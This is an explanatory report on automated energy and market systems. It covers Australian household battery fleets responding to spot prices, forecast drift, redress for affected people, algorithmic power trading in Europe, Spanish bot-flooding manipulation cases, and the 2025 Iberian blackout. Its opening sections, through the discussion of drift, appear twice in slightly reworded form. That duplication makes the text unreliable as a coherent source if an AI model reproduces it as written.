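# Machine-to-machine infrastructure: how automated energy, transport and financial systems can stop serving their users, and why redress is hard

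## What is machine-to-machine infrastructure, and what does it mean for it to drift?

Machine-to-machine infrastructure is the part of the electricity, transport and financial systems in which devices or programs exchange signals and act on them without a person approving each action. Examples include a home battery that discharges when the wholesale price of power jumps, a traffic signal that stays green because a road sensor has detected a queue, and a program that sells shares because another program's sale has moved the price.

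The older form of the technology, telemetry, only sent measurements, such as voltages or tank levels, automatically to a distant control room, where a person read them and decided what to do. SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) systems let the same staff send commands back. Then engineers began to connect the output of one machine directly to the input of another. One machine's response can then be a signal to another, which makes possible a cascade, in which each automatic response triggers the next.

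*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025), a study of how AI systems might affect one another on a power grid, describes human staff using SCADA and energy-management software as the backbone of grid operation today. But much now happens at lower levels of the system that these staff neither order nor see.

### From a price to a battery and back

Australia's National Electricity Market, which serves the east and south of the country, has a loop of this kind that its own institutions have documented in detail. The Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) runs the market and the Australian Energy Market Commission (AEMC) makes its rules. The loop goes like this:

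1. Every five minutes AEMO forecasts how much power the market will need. It works up through the bids of large generators and batteries, cheapest first, until supply meets the forecast. The last bid it needs sets the spot price.
2. An aggregator, a company that controls many household devices and sells their combined response to the grid or market, runs a program that reads this price. The program compares it with the charge in each battery, the prices forecast for later in the day and any limits in the customers' contracts.
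3. If the price is high enough, the program sends a discharge command to the whole fleet, which the industry calls a virtual power plant.
4. Each battery feeds its own house, which draws less from the street. Any surplus flows out to the grid.
5. Demand comes in below AEMO's forecast. The generators are now producing too much, the frequency of the grid rises above its target of 50 hertz, and other machines, whose owners earn money for keeping them ready, pull it back.
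6. AEMO calculates again, for a grid from which part of the demand has gone. The new price comes out lower than it otherwise would have, and the aggregator's program reads that one too.

*Integrating price-responsive resources into the NEM* (AEMC, 2024) describes a flaw in the first step. AEMO cannot tell what the aggregators' programs are about to do, so it forecasts demand as though price had no effect on it. The spot price is then higher than necessary, some plants run to meet demand that never occurs, and somebody has to pay for the correction in step five.

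In January 2020, a fleet of home batteries in South Australia charged ahead of an expected price spike and discharged when the spike came, according to *Virtual Power Plant demonstration in Australia shows financial and network value*, a report by the trade outlet Energy-Storage.news. Acting on a predicted price fits the definition in the Australian Energy Regulator's *Price-responsive reporting guideline* (2025), under which a device counts as price-responsive if it can react to forecast prices as well as actual ones.

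Less of the grid works like this than the number of batteries suggests. In a speech, AEMO's chief executive reported over 400,000 new home batteries in twelve months (AEMO, 2026), but only around 14% of consumer batteries are coordinated by an aggregator or something similar, according to an AEMO estimate cited by Energy-Storage.news in *Reliability outlook improves, but Australia’s NEM still needs system security investment*. The effect on prices is easier to see with large batteries, which bid directly into the five-minute calculation. Newsbase, another trade outlet, cites AEMO data showing that batteries set the price nearly 40% of the time during the evening peak in the last quarter of 2025, up from less than 5% a year earlier. Household batteries cannot yet set the price and affect it only by changing demand.

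### Where a person could step in

The frequency correction happens within seconds, too fast for anyone to step in. Control-room staff can override the five-minute dispatch if they notice something wrong in time. The aggregator's staff can change their program, but they have to find the problem first. AEMO's *NEM Virtual Power Plant Demonstrations* (2021) describes a trial from 2019 to 2021 in which aggregators whose batteries had failed to deliver responded by checking every system once a day. Some households in the trial had contracts that restricted what the aggregator could do with their battery, but a customer exercises that control only once, at signing.

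Correcting the rules takes far longer than the five minutes in which the loop repeats. AEMO's *Price Responsive Reporting* describes a monitoring scheme in which AEMO publishes figures on forecast accuracy each quarter and a commentary each year. AEMO asked for a rule change in January 2023, according to its *Integrating Price Responsive Resources into the NEM (IPRR)*, and the AEMC made the rule in December 2024. The rule will let aggregators bid household batteries into dispatch, so AEMO will have to guess less about what those batteries will do. It starts on 23 May 2027, more than four years after AEMO asked for it, according to AEMO's *Integrating price responsive resources into the National Electricity Market* (2025). Joining will be voluntary, so some of the guessing will continue.

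Having a person review each command would lose most of the benefits of automation, of which speed is the clearest example. During the trial, household fleets helped steady the grid when South Australia lost its connection to Victoria and when large generators tripped, and in these events a phone call would have come too late.

Coordinating household devices could also lower costs. Energy Consumers Australia (2026), an advocacy body for households, cites modelling for the AEMC that puts the benefit at around A$45 billion, mostly from cheaper wholesale power and shared by all consumers. It also explains that timing matters because spot prices above A$5,000 per megawatt-hour, which occur less than 0.5% of the time, still have a material effect on the average price. A program can monitor prices for those few intervals all year. The A$45 billion is a model's projection, and it assumes far more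 coordination than a 14% sign-up rate provides.

Rooftop panels and other consumer equipment at times meet more than 60% of the market's demand, but the panels stop producing in the evening, so some midday power has to be stored for use then. The Melbourne Energy Institute's *QED Q2 2026 MEI Briefing* (2026) shows home batteries doing this, with demand on the grid moving from the evening peak into the day. Average wholesale prices in that quarter were 47% lower than a year earlier, but the batteries explain only part of the fall because the weather was also mild.

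### Kinds of action and kinds of software

When the grid's frequency fell below 49.85 hertz, the South Australian batteries discharged to bring it back up. This is physical control, in which a machine changes a voltage, flow, speed or position to keep a physical quantity within limits. On a separate occasion, the batteries charged ahead of the price spike. This was a market action, which means responding to a price or placing an order to buy or sell. Algorithmic trading, in which a program sets the timing, price or quantity of orders with little or no human intervention, consists entirely of market actions.

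Decisions about a named person are a separate category, which includes blocking a customer's payment, suspending a driver's account or cutting off a household's supply. The hardware may be the same as in physical control. For example, a company that sells solar panels on instalments can switch a customer's panels off remotely when its records show that the customer has missed a payment. Legal rights to an explanation or a human review mostly apply to decisions of this kind, although a price spike or a blackout can do the same household as much harm without any program having singled it out.

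The same action can be controlled by different kinds of software. With fixed rules, an engineer has written the response in advance, such as discharging a battery when grid frequency falls below 49.85 hertz. Solvers that pick the cheapest set of power plants also count as fixed rules, since people specified both the quantity to minimise and the limits to respect. A learned model gets its behaviour from data; for example, it can use past records to learn how cloud cover affects solar output, without anyone writing out the relation. An AI agent is software that uses such models to choose and carry out a series of actions towards a task, often with a large language model (the technology behind chatbots) selecting the steps.

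In grids, and probably in most infrastructure that moves physical things, fixed rules and solvers still take most of the actions in 2026, while learned models forecast and advise. The evidence for this is consistent descriptions by people close to the equipment, not a count of installations. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026), a tutorial from July, lists the working software of a grid as forecasting models, simulators, solvers and controllers, and reports that power researchers have only started to explore agents. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (2026), from the same month, presents agents for transmission companies as a first step, and those agents run simulations for planners without touching the live grid. Both papers come from people who want agents to succeed, which makes their modest claims about present use more believable. Learned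 models that do reach the control room tend to serve as advisers. ERCOT, the operator of the Texas grid, describes them in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) as a source of recommendations for its staff.

Nine government agencies from seven countries describe a similar arrangement in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), led by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and its Australian counterpart. They place predictive models near the equipment and language models at the business level above it. Their non-binding advice to owners is to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, and they write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". The agencies also note that some modern controllers already run small pre-trained models for jobs such as load balancing,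 so even at the lowest level, control no longer always relies on fixed rules alone.

The type of software matters less than one might expect to whether a system serves its users, because everything that went wrong in the battery loop above could go wrong with fixed rules alone.

### Drift

Every automated system has an objective, the quantity its builders set it to maximise, minimise or hold steady. AEMO's dispatch calculation minimises the cost of meeting forecast demand. An aggregator's program might maximise revenue within the terms of its contracts, which differs somewhat from what the household wants from its battery.

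What people want is usually hard to measure, so builders use a proxy, a measurable stand-in. AEMO calls spot prices "a proxy for the power system's need for energy". The operator is the organisation that runs the system and can change its settings. Here, AEMO is the operator of the dispatch, and the aggregator is the operator of the fleet. Grid engineers also use the word for control-room staff. An affected person is anyone who bears the result, customer or not, such as the neighbour who owns no battery and pays the market price.

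Drift is a growing gap between what an automated system pursues and what the people it serves need, whether or not anything has malfunctioned. For example, AEMO's demand forecast ignored how customers respond to prices. The AEMC says this omission had little consequence when few customers could respond. As people bought batteries, actual demand moved away from the forecast, even though the method had not changed and still worked as designed.

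The AEMC hired consultants to estimate what would happen by 2050 if nothing changed. They put the waste at roughly A$1.5 to 1.8 billion in present value, and the extra cost to consumers at A$12 to 13 billion, most of it a transfer to generators. I would not rely on the exact sums, because the consultants did not model the new plants that such prices would attract. Those plants would presumably reduce the overpayment, but they would also cost money to build, so the AEMC thinks the waste figure is too low.

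## What is machine-to-machine infrastructure, and what does it mean for it to drift?

Machine-to-machine infrastructure is the part of the electricity, transport and financial systems in which devices or programs exchange signals and act on them without a person approving each action. Examples include a home battery that discharges when the wholesale price of power jumps, a traffic signal that stays green because a road sensor has detected a queue, and a program that sells shares because another program's sale has moved the price.

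The older form of the technology, telemetry, automatically sent measurements such as voltages or tank levels to a distant control room, where a person read them and decided what to do. SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) systems let the same staff send commands back. Engineers then began to connect the output of one machine directly to the input of another. With this connection, one machine's automatic response can trigger another's, which can trigger a third, in a chain called a cascade.

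*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025), a study of how AI systems might affect one another on a power grid, describes human staff using SCADA and energy-management software as the backbone of grid operation today. But a good deal now happens at lower levels of the system without those staff ordering or seeing it.

### From a price to a battery and back

Australia's National Electricity Market, which serves the east and south of the country, has a loop of this kind that its own institutions have documented in detail. The Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) runs the market and the Australian Energy Market Commission (AEMC) makes its rules. The loop goes like this:

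1. Every five minutes AEMO forecasts how much power the market will need. It works up through the bids of large generators and batteries, cheapest first, until supply meets the forecast. The last bid it needs sets the spot price.
2. An aggregator, a company that controls many household devices and sells their combined response to the grid or market, runs a program that reads this price. The program compares it with the charge in each battery, the prices expected later in the day and any limits in the customers' contracts.
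3. If the price is high enough, the program sends a discharge command to the whole fleet, which the industry calls a virtual power plant.
4. Each battery feeds its own house, which draws less from the street. Any surplus flows out to the grid.
5. Demand comes in below AEMO's forecast. The generators are now producing too much, the frequency of the grid rises above its target of 50 hertz, and other machines, whose owners earn money for keeping them ready, pull it back.
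6. AEMO calculates again, for a grid from which part of the demand has gone. The new price comes out lower than it otherwise would have, and the aggregator's program reads that one too.

*Integrating price-responsive resources into the NEM* (AEMC, 2024) describes a flaw in the first step. AEMO cannot tell what the aggregators' programs are about to do, so it forecasts demand as though price had no effect on it. The spot price is then higher than necessary, some plants run to meet demand that doesn't occur, and somebody has to pay for the correction in step five.

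Home batteries were already responding to forecast prices in January 2020. Energy-Storage.news, a trade outlet, reported in *Virtual Power Plant demonstration in Australia shows financial and network value* that a South Australian fleet charged before an expected price spike and discharged when it came. Under the Australian Energy Regulator's *Price-responsive reporting guideline* (2025), a device counts as price-responsive if it can react to forecast prices as well as actual ones.

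Less of the grid works like this than the number of batteries suggests. AEMO's chief executive said in a speech that over 400,000 new home batteries were added in twelve months (AEMO, 2026). But aggregators or similar schemes coordinate only around 14% of consumer batteries, according to an AEMO estimate reported by the trade outlet Energy-Storage.news in *Reliability outlook improves, but Australia’s NEM still needs system security investment*. The effect on prices is easier to see with large batteries, which bid directly into the five-minute calculation. Newsbase, another trade outlet, reports from AEMO data that batteries set the price nearly 40% of the time during the evening peak in the last quarter of 2025, up from less than 5% a year earlier. Household fleets cannot yet set the price and affect it only by changing demand.

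### Where a person could step in

The frequency correction happens within seconds, too fast for anyone to intervene. Control-room staff can override the five-minute dispatch if they notice a problem in time. The aggregator's staff can change their program, but they have to find the problem first. AEMO's *NEM Virtual Power Plant Demonstrations* (2021) describes a trial, begun in 2019, in which aggregators whose batteries had failed to deliver responded by checking every system once a day. Some households in the trial had contracts that restricted the use of their batteries, a form of control the customer exercises only once, at signing.

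Correcting the rules takes far longer. AEMO's *Price Responsive Reporting* describes a monitoring scheme in which AEMO publishes forecast accuracy figures each quarter and a commentary each year. AEMO asked for a rule change in January 2023, according to its *Integrating Price Responsive Resources into the NEM (IPRR)*, and the AEMC made the rule in December 2024. The rule starts on 23 May 2027, according to AEMO's *Integrating price responsive resources into the National Electricity Market* (2025), more than four years after the request, while the loop it adjusts repeats every five minutes. It will allow companies to bid household batteries into dispatch, so that AEMO no longer has to guess what those batteries will do. Joining will be voluntary, so some of the guessing will continue.

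Requiring a person to approve each command would remove most of the benefits of automation, most clearly its speed. During the trial, household fleets helped to steady the grid when South Australia lost its connection to Victoria and when large generators tripped. In these events, a phone call would have come too late.

Coordinating household devices could also lower costs. Energy Consumers Australia (2026), an advocacy body for households, cites modelling for the AEMC that puts the benefit at around A$45 billion, mostly from cheaper wholesale power and shared by all consumers. It also explains that timing matters because spot prices above A$5,000 per megawatt-hour materially affect the average price, even though they occur less than 0.5% of the time. A program can monitor prices all year for those few intervals. However, the A$45 billion is a model's projection, and a 14% share is probably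 far short of the coordination it assumes.

According to AEMO, consumers' own equipment, mainly rooftop solar panels, at times meets more than 60% of the market's demand. The panels stop generating in the evening, so midday power has to be stored for use then. The Melbourne Energy Institute's *QED Q2 2026 MEI Briefing* (2026) shows home batteries doing this, with demand on the grid moving from the evening peak into the day. Average wholesale prices that quarter were 47% lower than a year earlier, partly because of the batteries and partly because the weather was mild.

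### Kinds of action and kinds of software

The South Australian batteries carried out both physical control and market actions. In physical control, a machine changes a voltage, flow, speed or position to keep some physical quantity within limits. The batteries did this when the grid's frequency fell below 49.85 hertz and they discharged to bring it back up. Responding to five frequency events within a day earned the fleet A$132,047. A market action is a response to a price or an order to buy or sell, and the batteries took one when they charged ahead of the price spike. Algorithmic trading, in which a program sets the timing, price or quantity of orders with little or no human intervention, consists entirely of market actions.

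Automated decisions about a named person are a separate category. A program might block a customer's payment, suspend a driver's account or cut off a household's supply. The hardware may be the same as in physical control. For example, a company that sells solar panels on instalments can use an ordinary remote switch to turn off a customer's panels, but it does so because that customer's record shows that a payment has not arrived. Legal rights to an explanation or a human review mostly apply to decisions of this sort, and not to price spikes or blackouts, which can harm the same household as much without any program singling it out.

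The same action can be controlled by different types of software. With fixed rules, an engineer writes the response in advance, such as discharging a battery when grid frequency falls below 49.85 hertz. Solvers that pick the cheapest set of power plants also count as fixed rules, because people specify the quantity to minimise and the limits to respect. A learned model gets its behaviour from data, for example by estimating from past records how cloud cover affects solar output. An AI agent uses such models to choose and carry out a series of actions towards a task, often with a large language model (the technology behind chatbots) selecting the steps.

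In grids, and probably in most infrastructure that moves physical things, fixed rules and solvers still take most of the actions in 2026, while learned models forecast and advise. The evidence for this is consistent descriptions by people close to the equipment, not a count of installations. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026), a tutorial from July, lists a grid's working software as forecasting models, simulators, solvers and controllers, and notes that power researchers have only started to explore agents. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (2026), from the same month, presents its agents for transmission companies as a first step, and they run simulation studies, not the live grid. Both papers come from people who want agents to succeed, so their modest accounts of present use are more believable. Learned models that reach the control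 room tend to be used for advice. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), from the operator of the Texas grid, describes them as a source of recommendations for its staff.

Nine government agencies from seven countries, led by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, describe much the same arrangement in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). They place predictive models near the equipment and language models in the business offices above it. They advise owners to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, and write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". Owners may ignore this advice. The agencies also note that some modern controllers already run small pre-trained models for jobs such as load balancing, so even close to the machinery, control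 is becoming less purely rule-based.

Whether a system serves its users depends less on the type of software than one might expect. The forecasting flaw in the battery loop, for example, can occur in software that doesn't learn or use AI.

### Drift

Every automated system has an objective, the quantity its builders set it to maximise, minimise or hold steady. AEMO's dispatch calculation minimises the cost of meeting forecast demand. An aggregator's program might maximise revenue within the terms of its contracts, but the household wants something slightly different from its battery.

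What people want is usually hard to measure, so builders use a measurable stand-in, called a proxy. AEMO calls spot prices "a proxy for the power system's need for energy". The operator is the organisation that runs the system and can change its settings. Here, AEMO operates the dispatch and the aggregator operates the fleet. Grid engineers also use the word for control-room staff. An affected person is anyone who bears the result, customer or not, such as the neighbour who owns no battery and pays the market price.

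Drift is a growing gap between what an automated system pursues and what the people it serves need, whether or not anything has malfunctioned. AEMO's demand forecast is an example. It ignored customers' responses to prices, an omission that the AEMC says had little consequence when few customers could respond. As people bought batteries, actual demand moved away from the forecast, even though the method still worked as its designers intended.

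The AEMC hired consultants to estimate the cost up to 2050 if nothing changed. They estimated waste of roughly A$1.5 to 1.8 billion in present value, and found that consumers would also overpay generators by A$12 to 13 billion. The consultants did not model the new plants that such prices would attract. These plants would presumably reduce the overpayment, but they would also cost money to build, so the AEMC thinks the waste figure is too low. The estimates are more reliable as evidence that these costs would arise than as a measure of their size.

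Two kinds of failure in the battery trial show how a malfunction differs from drift. In some cases, a firmware upgrade had changed a battery's settings by mistake, and the battery did not deliver the frequency response that its aggregator had sold. Restoring the settings fixes this. In other cases, the batteries under-delivered because they had to charge to counter a high grid frequency but also had to discharge because the spot price was high. Aggregators dealt with this by preventing the batteries from responding to prices while the frequency is outside its normal band. This conflict shows that a system can fail at its purpose even when every component works, but a single conflict is not drift, because drift has to grow.

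Nor is it drift when somebody games the system on purpose, say a trader who places fake orders to set off other people's programs. There the harm comes from a person's intent, and stopping the person stops the harm. (Drift can make gaming easier, since a bad proxy is an invitation.)

Drift is hardest to distinguish from a fair trade-off. In another South Australian trial, the local network company let some battery owners export up to 10 kilowatts, twice the standard limit, when the lines had room. In exchange, it could cut their exports when the lines were full. On a sunny spring weekend, those owners lose some income and the network stays within its limits. This is a fair trade-off because they knew the terms and benefited from the higher limit. The arrangement would drift if the cutbacks grew year after year while nobody revisited the terms.

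Engineers use "model drift" more narrowly, to mean that a learned model loses accuracy because the world no longer resembles its training data. Either kind of drift can occur without the other. An aggregator's price forecasts might stay accurate for a decade while its program gets steadily better at earning money in ways that don't benefit the household.

### Contestation, recourse and redress

Suppose the solar company's program switches off a family's panels because it failed to match a payment the family had made. Contestation means challenging the decision as wrong before someone who can change it, so the family sends its receipt to an employee who can switch the panels back on. Recourse means changing one's own circumstances to get a better decision next time. For example, the family could start paying a week early so that a slow match no longer matters, but this only adapts to the error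 and leaves the first decision in place. Redress means putting the harm right through reversal, correction or compensation, which here might mean restoring the power, correcting the payment record and paying for the food that spoiled. A family can win its challenge and have its power restored without getting any other redress.

The neighbour without a battery is worse placed. She pays slightly too much because AEMO's forecast left out everyone else's batteries, but no program made a decision about her, so she has no record to dispute and no employee to send it to. She can do nothing to get a better result next time except buy a battery. The rule change that starts in May 2027 will help her, but it will not refund what she has already paid.

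## How do machines run the electricity system?

The Australian battery loop passes through several layers of automation, from devices that react in milliseconds to markets that schedule supply hours ahead. Each layer has its own objective, and different organisations set these objectives. In Australia, AEMO runs both the market and the physical dispatch. The layers are easier to tell apart in most of Europe, where companies trade on power exchanges and separate grid operators keep the physical system stable.

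| Layer | Speed | Objective | Who sets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection relays and inverters | Milliseconds to about a second | Keep the equipment within safe electrical limits | Plant owners and manufacturers, within grid rules |
| Frequency and voltage control | Seconds | Hold frequency at 50 hertz and voltage within a permitted range | Grid operators and regulators |
| Trading programs | Minutes or less | Make money for the trader | Trading companies, sometimes using a vendor's software |
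| Market-clearing algorithms | Hours | Find the trades with the largest total gain that the lines can carry | Power exchanges, with regulators' approval |

### From milliseconds to hours

A protection relay measures voltage, current or frequency and opens a switch, or "trips", when the reading crosses a threshold. Inverters, which turn the direct current of a solar panel or battery into the alternating current of the grid, contain similar protection. The main settings are the threshold and a delay, which keeps a brief spike from disconnecting anything. EPRI (2025), an American research institute for the power industry, gives typical settings for Spanish plants connected at 400 kilovolts (kV). These plants trip after about a second at about 1.11 times the nominal voltage, or 444 kV, and after about 0.2 seconds at 1.2 times the nominal voltage.

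Owners have a reason to set a low threshold for disconnecting their equipment, because they occasionally lose a little output if it is too low but risk a burnt-out transformer if it is too high. However, grid rules require equipment to stay connected through moderate disturbances, because losing many plants at once is far more dangerous for the grid than for any one plant.

European grid operators have known about this conflict since at least 2014. That year their association, ENTSO-E, warned in *Dispersed Generation Impact on CE Region Security* that some countries had a large capacity of small generators whose frequency settings for automatic disconnection did not match the limits of the transmission system. Germany and Italy led a change in the requirements so that new units would stay connected between 47.5 and 51.5 hertz. A similar mismatch in voltage settings contributed to the 2025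 blackout in Spain and Portugal.

The second layer, frequency and voltage control, is meant to keep the grid away from those thresholds. Frequency is nearly the same across a connected grid and shows whether total generation matches total demand, so a power plant hundreds of kilometres away can help correct it. Voltage varies from place to place and needs local correction.

The main tool for correcting voltage is reactive power, which flows back and forth between the lines and the equipment connected to them without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage nearby, and equipment that supplies it raises the voltage. A long line that carries little current supplies reactive power, so voltage tends to rise when lines are lightly loaded. Some of the correction is automatic, but ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025) also lists several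 manual methods, such as switching lines in and out or connecting shunt reactors, which are large coils that absorb reactive power.

Trading programs and market-clearing algorithms decide which plants are scheduled to run. In Europe's main short-term auction, companies submit bids for each period of the following day, and an algorithm chooses the combination that gives buyers and sellers the largest total gain without overloading the connections between countries. After the auction, companies keep trading on a continuous intraday market, for example when a wind forecast changes. Many companies automate this trading.

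The market layers also affect the physical ones. When the price goes negative, a solar plant's owner may have to pay to deliver power, and so has good reason to cut output quickly. Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026) describes such cuts as a source of abrupt changes in power flow, which put stress on the grid. Each cut can still make sense for the owner, because the price does not reflect the local voltage.

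### How much of the trading is automated

Most of the European figures come from ACER, the EU agency that coordinates national energy regulators and monitors wholesale trading for abuse. ACER's first-quarter report, *REMIT Quarterly* (2026), gives a total of over 30 million transactions a day in 2025, up from one million in 2015. The full 2025 count is higher, because this figure excludes data from the system that links Europe's intraday markets. According to press figures cited by ACER, automated systems executed 70% of the volume traded in 2024 on EPEX, one of the largest European power exchanges, up from 44% in 2020.

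Another sign is the number of orders per trade, counting each change or cancellation as another order. This ratio has grown steadily since 2016 on continuous intraday electricity markets and exponentially for a leading Dutch gas contract. A program can revise an order dozens of times with almost no effort, while a person at a screen has little reason to do so.

These figures measure automation, which is a broader category than AI. ACER's guidance counts vendor software of any complexity as algorithmic trading, so the category includes programs with three fixed rules as well as learned models. The EPEX share also covers only short-term trading. By ACER's figures, day-ahead and intraday trading together made up about 10% of the electricity volume traded in 2025, and almost all the rest was in contracts for later delivery. Despite its small volume, short-term trading is important because it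 settles what power plants do in the next few hours.

Companies that trade this way have had to notify their national regulator and ACER since the EU revised its rules in 2024. Only 671 of 21,169 registered participants (about 3%) have done so. ACER contrasts this with the extensive automation its analysts observe and warns that failing to notify may be a breach. The 3% figure probably exaggerates the gap, because only 2,812 participants were active on organised marketplaces in the first quarter of 2026. If all 671 were among them, the share would be about 24%. That still looks low beside the 70% on EPEX, although a few large firms could account for most of the automated volume. Regulators should have better information from late 2027, when trade reports will have to identify the algorithm used.

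According to ACER, algorithmic trading lets more companies take part, makes it easier to find someone to trade with, and narrows the gap between buying and selling prices. It may also reduce short-term volatility, and it avoids some human errors. With more competition, trading should cost less for everyone else. ACER adds that the energy transition creates more data to analyse and pushes trading closer to the moment of delivery, which suits programs better than people.

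These benefits are plausible, but the evidence for them is thinner than the evidence that automation has grown. ACER takes most of them from the preamble of an EU law on financial markets and a publication by the Dutch financial regulator, and says they are also relevant to energy. Its evidence for the risks comes partly from energy traders interviewed for a study by the Dutch competition authority. They said the speed of algorithmic trading made the market less transparent, and rapid movements on a trading screen can make it hard to determine the price at all. Neither the evidence for the benefits nor the evidence for the risks measures how automated trading has affected household bills.

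### Bots at the front of the queue

Spain has the clearest documented cases of traders using bots to gain an unfair advantage in a European electricity market. In 2024, the Spanish regulator, CNMC, sanctioned three companies, Neuro Energía y Gestión, Gesternova and Axpo Iberia, for manipulating the continuous intraday market. ACER says the decisions are subject to appeal, so what follows is CNMC's account.

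At the time, the exchange, OMIE, queued orders in the sequence they arrived. A sell order's place in the queue mattered most when grid operators released additional capacity on the connection with France, because the seller at the front could then match with the most profitable buy orders. The companies' bots submitted large numbers of orders, most of which were allegedly not genuine and lacked the minimum information OMIE needed to validate them. These orders were meant to load the computer system that formed the queue, so that the companies' genuine sell orders would take the first places and get the best matches.

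The strategy exploited the market's rule of ranking sellers by arrival time, so it didn't require a good forecast or a lower price. The rule seems fair among people, but a company can game it if it can also slow down the system that does the ranking. The gaming was deliberate rather than a result of drift, but it relied on a weakness in the market's own rule.

OMIE had noticed disruptive activity before the period that CNMC investigated. In April 2022, it introduced monitoring and controls for bots to protect the platform and prevent delays for all participants. The conduct that CNMC sanctioned came later, between August 2022 and March 2023 for Neuro and between September and December 2022 for the other two. A rule that took effect on 4 March 2023 orders the queue by the best offered price. This removes the reward for arriving first, so a company gains much less by flooding the system.

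ACER (2026) reported in August that it is adapting its market surveillance to algorithmic trading and that it had 453 possible breaches of all kinds under review at the end of June. It can detect patterns across countries that one exchange might miss. But national regulators still handle most investigations and penalties, and the CNMC decisions came more than a year after the conduct ended.

### Before the Iberian blackout

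The grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed at 12:33 pm on 28 April 2025. More than 50 million people lost power, for up to 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in parts of Spain, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, an account of the official findings. A panel of 49 experts from European grid operators and regulators investigated the collapse and published its final report in March 2026. The panel's presentation of that report, ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), describes the event as the first European blackout caused by overvoltage.

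It was an ordinary, sunny spring day. Spain was exporting about 5 gigawatts, and solar and wind farms in the south-west were producing much of the supply. Most of these plants operated at a fixed power factor, which means they absorbed reactive power in a constant ratio to the ordinary power they generated.

Suppose a solar farm generates 100 units of ordinary power and absorbs 20 units of reactive power. If it halves its output, it absorbs only 10, because its controls tie absorption to output and do not respond to voltage. The voltage nearby then rises, even if it was already too high. A plant in voltage control mode would absorb more as the voltage rose. Industry associations said in a statement carried by Strategic Energy that Spanish renewable plants had no legal permission to take part in voltage control at the time of the blackout. Spain changed the procedure for voltage control on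 12 June 2025, six weeks after the blackout.

Large conventional power stations were mainly responsible for controlling voltage, but several of them delivered the required amount of reactive power less than 75% of the time. The rules did not specify how quickly a plant had to respond to changing voltage, and a plant that fell short faced no financial penalty. Few such plants were also available. One in Andalusia dropped out on the evening of the 27th, and after a security assessment the next morning, the Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica, decided that it did not need a replacement for the rest of the day.

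EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) found that the number of voltage-controlling units scheduled that day was the lowest recorded in 2025. Iberdrola and Endesa, which own power plants in Spain, sponsored the review, so they had an interest in how it treated Red Eléctrica's decisions. The count is easier to check than a judgement about whether it was too low.

In the half hour before the collapse, power and voltage on the grid began to oscillate. From 12:03 to 12:08, they swung back and forth at 0.63 hertz, mostly within Spain and Portugal. From 12:19 to 12:22, they swung at about 0.2 hertz, a slower and well-known pattern in which distant parts of the European grid move against each other. Investigators traced the faster oscillation to one area of southern Spain, where the converters that connect equipment such as solar farms to the grid were unstable.

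Control-room staff in Spain and France followed an agreed protocol: they reduced exports from Spain to France, switched more lines into service and set the direct-current link between the two countries to carry a constant amount of power. The oscillations died down, but more lines now shared less power, and lightly loaded lines raise the voltage. EPRI is more critical of these measures than the panel is, arguing that they dealt with symptoms and left the cause in place.

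The shunt reactors could have absorbed the extra reactive power. However, staff had disconnected some of them when the voltage dipped during the oscillations, and someone had to decide to reconnect them and then do so manually. At 12:32, only about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected. EPRI counted more than a hundred manual switching actions that affected voltage that morning, and warned that fast switching can outpace the software that helps staff assess each step.

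### Ninety seconds

Power Magazine and the panel's presentations give this sequence:

- At 12:32:00, voltages began to rise at many points. Large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 megawatts (MW), and another 208 MW of smaller wind and solar units cut their output or disconnected. Local networks also drew about 317 MW more from the transmission grid, partly because rooftop solar systems had tripped.
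- At 12:32:57, overvoltage protection tripped a transformer near Granada, cutting off 355 MW of generation.
- At 12:33:16, solar plants connected to two substations near Badajoz tripped, with a loss of 727 MW.
- Over the next two seconds, another 928 MW of wind and solar generation disconnected in five provinces.
- At 12:33:19, Spain and Portugal began to fall out of step with the rest of Europe.
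- By 12:33:21, protection devices had opened all the alternating-current lines to Morocco and France.
- At 12:33:24, the direct-current link to France, which was still exporting power, disconnected too.

Spain had lost more than 2.5 gigawatts of generation before its grid fell out of synchronism. That was roughly a tenth of the country's demand at the time, which Digital Substation, a trade outlet, puts at 25.6 gigawatts. The loss was serious, and its effect on voltage made it much harder to contain.

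Disconnecting a plant protected it, but the plant also stopped absorbing reactive power. This raised the voltage for the plants still connected, and more of them reached their own disconnection thresholds. Each disconnection also took ordinary power off the lines. As small solar systems disconnected and higher voltage increased consumption, local networks drew more power from the transmission grid. According to the panel, this reduced the load on some of the grid's lines and raised the voltage again.

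The last line of automatic defence was load shedding, which disconnects customers when the frequency falls too low. When generation is short, this brings demand back into balance with supply. Carbon Brief's *What we do and do not know about the blackout* reports that the frequency dropped to 48 hertz and the system started to disconnect consumers. The panel found that load shedding worked as designed in both countries. But disconnecting customers also removes equipment that absorbs reactive power, and leaves the lines more lightly loaded. EPRI notes that load shedding can make an overvoltage worse. Many schemes also disconnect rooftop solar panels along with the homes, which removes some generation when it is already short.

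Even the official scale for classifying incidents was poorly suited to an event as fast as the blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025. Spanish voltage was above 1.1 times the nominal level for 16 seconds, according to an extract from the final report reproduced in *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025 en España y Portugal (ENTSO-E)* (2026). The scale counts a voltage violation only after 30 seconds, so Spain recorded none, even though high voltage contributed to the trips.

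### Which units tripped too early

The European standard range for a 400 kV grid is 380 to 420 kV. Spanish rules allowed up to 435 kV at times, but generators only had to stay connected up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on when they entered service. So the grid could legally operate at a voltage at which some plants were free to disconnect, and even plants with compliant settings had little or no margin.

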